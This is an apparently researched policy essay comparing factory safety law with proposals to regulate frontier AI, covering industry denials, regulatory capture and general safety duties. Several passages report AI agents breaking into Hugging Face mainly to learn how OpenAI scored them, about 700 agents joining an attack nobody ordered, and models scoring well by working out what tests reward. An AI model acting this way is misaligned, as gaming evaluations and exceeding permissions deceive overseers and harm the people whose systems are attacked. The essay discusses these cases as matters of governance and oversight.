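Suppose that an independent body investigates the same 1,000 hazards. It finds nothing in 20 percent of the real cases, which is 60, and in 80 percent of the unreal ones, which is 560. When it finds nothing, the chance that the hazard is real is 60 in 620, or about 10 percent. When it finds something, the chance is 240 in 380, or about 63 percent. The body makes many mistakes, but its answer depends far more than the industry's on whether the hazard is real.

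The starting figure also matters. Saracci (2017), in *The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology*, warns that researchers' prior beliefs and conflicts of interest can distort their judgment of whether a hazard exists. The table applies the same invented error rates to three starting figures.

| Initial estimate that the hazard is real | After industry denies it | After an independent body finds nothing | After an independent body finds something |
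|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1% | 17% |
| 30% | 31% | 10% | 63% |
| 80% | 81% | 50% | 94% |

Two people who strongly disagree about AI risk will still strongly disagree after a company says its model is safe. An independent test gives both of them a reason to revise their views, though it does not fully resolve the disagreement.

Even an independent investigator needs enough time and access for a clean result to be strong evidence. The Surgeon General's committee of 1926, for example, could study only about two years' use of leaded gasoline. If limited time or access causes an investigator to miss 60 percent of real hazards instead of 20 percent, a clean result lowers the estimated chance that a hazard is real only from 30 percent to 24 percent. An evaluator who spends a few days with a new AI model and sees only what the developer provides may be in this position.

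Likewise, if a campaign group predicts disaster from nearly every new technology, its warning about AI hardly changes the odds that AI will cause one. A familiar argument from a company or a campaigner is weak evidence until independent evidence supports it.

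## Where the analogy between factories and AI breaks

Even if factory employers had been wrong about every hazard, opponents of AI rules could still be right, because frontier models are not much like factory machinery. Some of the differences make binding rules more urgent, while others make them harder to write, enforce or pass.

### Accidents that inspectors could count

Machinery in British mills killed about forty people a year in the 1850s and injured thousands. Because accidents were so common, inspectors could compare mills with and without strap-hooks and see within months that the hooks worked. Nobody can check a rule against AI catastrophes in this way. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent a year and a rule halves it. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be 90 percent with the rule and 82 percent without it, so such a decade would be almost no evidence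 that the rule had worked.

The gravest harms from AI might also be permanent. Makrehchi compares AI with nuclear technology in this respect and writes of "one-way doors" such as runaway automation or AI-made weapons. Much safety law has depended on being able to correct mistakes after an accident. A mill owner could fit a hook after a death, and the next worker was safer. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023) point out in *Robots Are Already Killing People* that American boiler rules followed a disaster at the Grover shoe factory in 1905, and new lifeboat rules followed the sinking of the Titanic.

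The risk of permanent harm is a reason to act early, but it is hard to justify any particular rule without past cases that show which precautions work. Lawmakers have to rely on near misses and forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive uses both in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Citing the Hugging Face break-in, he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better behaved swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The break-in happened, but the forecast rests on his estimate of how fast AI will improve.

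Factory law applies almost directly to machines that move. Schneier and Ottenheimer report that the 1970 Act already covers workplace robots, which caused 41 recorded deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Inspectors can count these deaths and write rules based on them, as they did for gears.

### Who bears the risk

People in a mill town knew who had lost an arm, but a frontier model could harm people anywhere, and most of them would have no dealings with the company that built it.

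The moral case for rules is stronger for AI than it was for factories. Mill owners could say that workers knew the shafts were dangerous, took wages for the job and were free to leave. That argument was weak when the worker was fourteen, but it had some force when the worker was a skilled adult. The public is not paid to accept the risk of an AI-assisted attack and cannot avoid it by quitting a job.

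AI safety rules are harder to win and keep, because people who share only a small chance of disaster cannot strike as the coal miners did. AI company employees are a partial substitute. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an appeal in July 2026 by 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other companies. These employees know more about the hazard than any miner's member of Congress did, but they are well paid to keep building AI.

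Dispersed risk has a political advantage because it reaches legislators and the rich. The *Henry Clay* fire may have led to a law so quickly because there were wealthy passengers aboard.

### A machine that changes and reacts to tests

A factory shaft hung in 1844 was the same shaft in 1856, and measuring its speed did not alter it, but AI models change over time and measuring them can alter them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Kinniment and Shetty's team works at METR, which had just finished a separate study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that study found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024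 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research.

If AI progress doubles in speed, as much changes during the two years a bill takes to pass as used to change in four. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from the METR study that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

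Models can also react to the test itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored them. An engineer can measure a machine guard's strength by loading it until it bends, but a model may score well partly because it has worked out what the test rewards.

Comparing AI safeguards to a fence around a factory machine is misleading if it suggests that one inspection before release is enough. The difference between the two weakens the case for one-time inspection and strengthens the case for continuous supervision. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. He cites bank supervisors as a precedent, and the factory inspectors of 1833 are an earlier one.

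Technological change can also make a good rule obsolete, as it did with the Red Flag Acts. According to an article on Lawfare, a legal website, many state and federal bills treat AI as one static technology, so their definitions may not fit future models.

### Developers who ask for rules

The largest difference is that several leading AI developers have said their own products could be catastrophic and have asked for rules. In the historical pattern, owners denied a danger that outsiders had found. No match company, for example, asked Parliament to regulate phosphorus before campaigners did.

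The analogy breaks only partly, because OpenAI's leaders favored rules for future systems while the company resisted rules on the ones it was selling. In 2023 they called for oversight of the most powerful future systems but warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Schneier and Ottenheimer, citing TIME, write that the company lobbied EU officials not to classify models like ChatGPT as high-risk. OpenAI also opposed S.B. 1047 in 2024.

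The requests became more specific in 2026. On June 2 OpenAI published *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which asks Congress to require evaluation before release. Khan (2026) analyzed it in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, and found that the federal evaluator could not block a release and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a plan that would let the government block releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's licensing of aircraft designs. He explains that Anthropic had earlier supported only transparency laws because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and that the risks "are clearly here" now.

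Altman and Brockman went further in one respect on November 30, when OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The post does not specify where that limit lies, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

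| Proposal, 2026 | Who would check | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2 | A federal center, plus private auditors | None |
| Anthropic, June 10 | A government agency or approved private evaluators | Government could block or reverse a release |
| Amodei, September | Evaluators inside each company | Evaluators verify and report; limits need wider agreement |
| Altman and Brockman, November 30 | Not stated | Not stated |

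The November proposal is a voluntary pledge. A legislature could make it a binding safety requirement, and then the choice of measure would matter a great deal.

OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower score means better prediction. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to the scores that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the week before. Kaplan called perplexity an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using perplexity alone as a limit.

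Kaplan's main reason is that developers train a model in two stages, and perplexity measures only the first, in which the model learns to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning, it learns to do things such as write code and solve science problems. A company at the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable by doing more reinforcement learning. Kaplan also thinks the score is easy to game.

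Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers a rough estimate of how much progress a cap would still allow. It compared models that anyone can download. Scores on an index of many benchmarks rose 52 percent as fast among models of equal perplexity as among the best of these models overall. If the index would otherwise gain ten points a year, a cap would still allow about five. Ivanov isn't sure that this transfers to the leading companies' models, and a cap would also give those companies a new reason to concentrate on the second stage. A cap would slow progress, but probably by less than half.

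### Steam mills, water mills and the 1833 Act

A company may ask for a rule because the rule will hurt its competitors more than itself. Economists have long argued about whether this explains the first effective Factory Act, passed in 1833. *Factory Regulation* (Marvel 1977) argued that large steam-powered mills gained from the Act at the expense of their water-powered rivals.

The *Labour of Children, etc., in Factories Act 1833* barred anyone under eighteen from working between 8:30 in the evening and 5:30 in the morning, and limited their day to twelve hours. The night-work ban covered both steam and water mills, with some exceptions. But steam power did not depend on the weather (Bottomley 2024), while a water mill stopped when its stream ran low. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, describes how workers then had to work extra hours to make up for the stoppage.

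Suppose two mill owners each want to run their mills 3,600 hours a year. The steam mill works twelve hours on 300 days. The water mill loses 50 of those days to drought and flood, so it has to run more than fourteen hours on the other 250. A strict twelve-hour limit doesn't affect the steam mill's output but cuts the water mill's by a sixth.

Other evidence fits Marvel's account. According to The Peel Web, a history site, manufacturers who gave evidence to the 1833 commission suggested appointing inspectors. *Factory reform in 1840s revised version* (2011) reports that the inspectors tended to defer to leading employers in their first years, until public agitation pushed them to be more independent. Jane Takes On History's blog post *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) compares the humanitarians and big mills to the alliance named by the economist Bruce Yandle, in which Baptists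 support a ban on selling alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers support it because they sell alcohol illegally. The post describes the parallel as plausible but questions whether Marvel definitively proved it.

There are good reasons to doubt Marvel's argument. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, small mills and water mills treated workers worst, so any law against cruelty would have hit them hardest, no matter who supported it. These mills were also already dying out, so the owners of steam mills had less to gain from the law. Galbi (1994) found that the share of children in cotton mills fell significantly before the Act, as experienced adult workers became available. This partly supports Marvel, since owners who had replaced children could support the law at little cost, but it also suggests that the law changed the industry less than it would have to for his argument to hold.

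Moos (2017), in *The Political Economy of State Regulation*, argues instead that the state stepped in because the labor market could not resolve owners' conflicts with one another and with their workers. On this view, an owner who wanted shorter hours might have been unable to afford them unless competitors had to shorten theirs too. That owner's support for a law would look, from outside, just like the scheme Marvel describes.

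### Weighing the suspicion of capture

The two explanations for why companies support regulation are just as hard to separate in AI. OpenAI says that cautious companies will fall behind without shared rules, which is Moos's explanation. Anthropic has already promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Amodei wants governments to require other companies to do the same. That could be what Fishback calls raising rivals' costs.

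Each rule's effect on competitors is easier to judge than anyone's motive. Khan calls evaluations and audits a "tollbooth" for a start-up entering the frontier tier, and observes that OpenAI's blueprint specifies neither the threshold nor who pays. A limit on capability at first helps the companies behind the leader, because it stops the leader and lets them catch up. Later it may favor whichever company has the largest safety team or the best reinforcement learning.

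The most suspicious part of OpenAI's blueprint, and the part that would take effect soonest, would have Congress override the states' frontier AI laws, including S.B. 53, and replace them with evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Khan warns that this could leave a gap with no working rules. OpenAI may simply want one set of rules instead of fifty, but it would benefit from the gap. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also wants federal law to override the states on frontier safety, though it would leave them free to regulate matters such as child safety. Khan also worries that if an agency updates its own standards, the most technically capable company before it can keep influencing them.

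Regulatory capture explains the details of the proposed rules better than it explains the warnings. A company could seek a barrier against start-ups without saying that its products might end in disaster. The warnings could also advertise the products' power, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic had just filed draft papers for a stock market listing when it asked for binding rules. But investors rarely like the government having the power to block a product. Some of the developers' actions also put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that the published scores help competitors. Both accounts come mainly from OpenAI, so they are modest evidence of sincerity.

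A self-interested request can still produce a good law. Fishback points out that large employers would have found it easier to win allies for rules that also made their rivals' workers safer. He cites economists who credit lobbying by large and unionized employers for OSHA's survival. If they are right, a company that gains from a rule may help keep it in force after the public loses interest.

The developers' requests strengthen the case for binding rules because they undermine the claim that only outsiders who do not understand the technology are worried, and they make it harder to argue that any rule would ruin the industry. But they don't make the developers' own drafts trustworthy, and legislators should be most careful about thresholds, federal override and who designs the tests.

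### General duties and detailed rules

If AI changes faster than legislatures can act, the form of a rule may matter as much as its strictness. Britain faced a slower version of this problem after 130 years of factory law. Parliament had passed statutes for one kind of workplace after another, with hundreds of detailed regulations under them, and some had absurd effects. In 1955 the House of Lords held that the fencing duty applied even to the part of a grinding wheel that workers had to use, much as Lord Campbell's court had once required owners to fence drums that were impossible to fence.

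In 1970 the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, who had run the nationalized coal industry. In its 1972 report, the committee concluded that there was too much safety law, that much of it was obsolete, and that it encouraged people to think of safety as the inspectors' business. The committee blamed apathy for many accidents, which resembles the competence argument, but it still wanted employers to be governed by one statute with broad duties and by practical codes that officials could update.

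The Health and Safety at Work Act, which followed in 1974, requires every employer to ensure the health and safety of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a miner's death, a court had interpreted similar words to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. A precaution that costs £100,000 and prevents £60,000 of expected harm would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the Act may well require it. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The Act also protects non-employees whom the business may endanger.

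Deaths of employees at work fell by roughly three-quarters over the next thirty years. Many mines, shipyards and steelworks closed in the same period, so the Act accounts for only part of the fall.

A duty like this would suit AI because it would cover hazards that the legislature never thought of. It would also protect outsiders, whereas OSHA's general duty protects only employees, and only from recognized hazards. The company, which has the data, would bear the burden of proof. OpenAI, for example, would have had to show that it could not reasonably have contained its agents better, whether or not any statute mentioned test environments. S.B. 53 adopts only half of the Robens approach, because companies write their own rules but no general duty sets how safe the result must be. The audits in OpenAI's blueprint would have the same weakness because, as Khan observes, they would test a company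 against its own framework.

General duties have drawbacks too. Mill owners had a fair complaint when inspectors kept changing their minds about what "securely fenced" meant, and an AI developer would have the same complaint about "reasonably practicable". Applying the test also requires estimating the risk, which is feasible for a break-in but close to guesswork for human extinction, so a general duty would probably work better for ordinary failures than for the worst ones.

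Detailed rules are clearer but age faster. A legal cap on perplexity, for instance, would become weaker every year as companies learned to get more from models below it. To change a binding rule, American agencies also have to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons, which takes time but, as Khan says, helps protect against capture. Britain compromises by keeping the duty in the statute and putting the details in an official code. A company that departs from the code can still show that it met the duty another way. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models works similarly.

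### Nuclear power, aviation and other comparisons

Many writers on AI policy compare AI to nuclear technology instead of factories. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that make this comparison. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology while AI has uses everywhere, that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that no event like Hiroshima has created agreement about the danger of AI.

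Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without being close. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, and make ambitious proposals respectable, since statesmen once seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body. It can also warn people what to avoid. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control through the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. China could see a limit on AI designed by the leading American companies in much the same way. Hatz also reports the researchers' caution that there is only one nuclear age to learn from and no way to rerun it.

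The works on domestic safety regulation are the closest to factory law. Some propose requiring AI developers to show in advance that their risks are below a set limit, as nuclear operators do. This is stricter than anything the mill owners faced, and it fits AI better because a regulator cannot wait for the first accident to learn which safeguards are needed.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that all such analogies mislead, a problem it calls the "analogy trap". Regulators who treat AI as a product concentrate on the moment it reaches the market. Those who treat it as a platform look for violations of individual rights and miss effects on society as a whole. The critique also applies to the factory comparison, which assumes a machine with an owner, whereas about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered. But the paper's alternative,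 treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society beside people, the state and companies, is another analogy. The paper concedes that reasoning by analogy is a normal and often successful way for institutions to learn.

Makrehchi would compare AI with nuclear technology for the worst risks, and with the Industrial Revolution and the spread of computers for the rest. He argues that no past technology has permanently escaped human governance. That is only partly reassuring, because if one had escaped and wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to record it. He also notes that AI spreads far more easily than fissile material, so treaties like those that worked for nuclear weapons may be too slow for AI.

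Schneier and Ottenheimer consider aviation perhaps the best model, because investigators examine every crash and the industry learns from it. Amodei also prefers it for now, but he expects that the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, and would then want stricter rules. Hatz warns that the most relevant analogy might change faster than researchers can study it.
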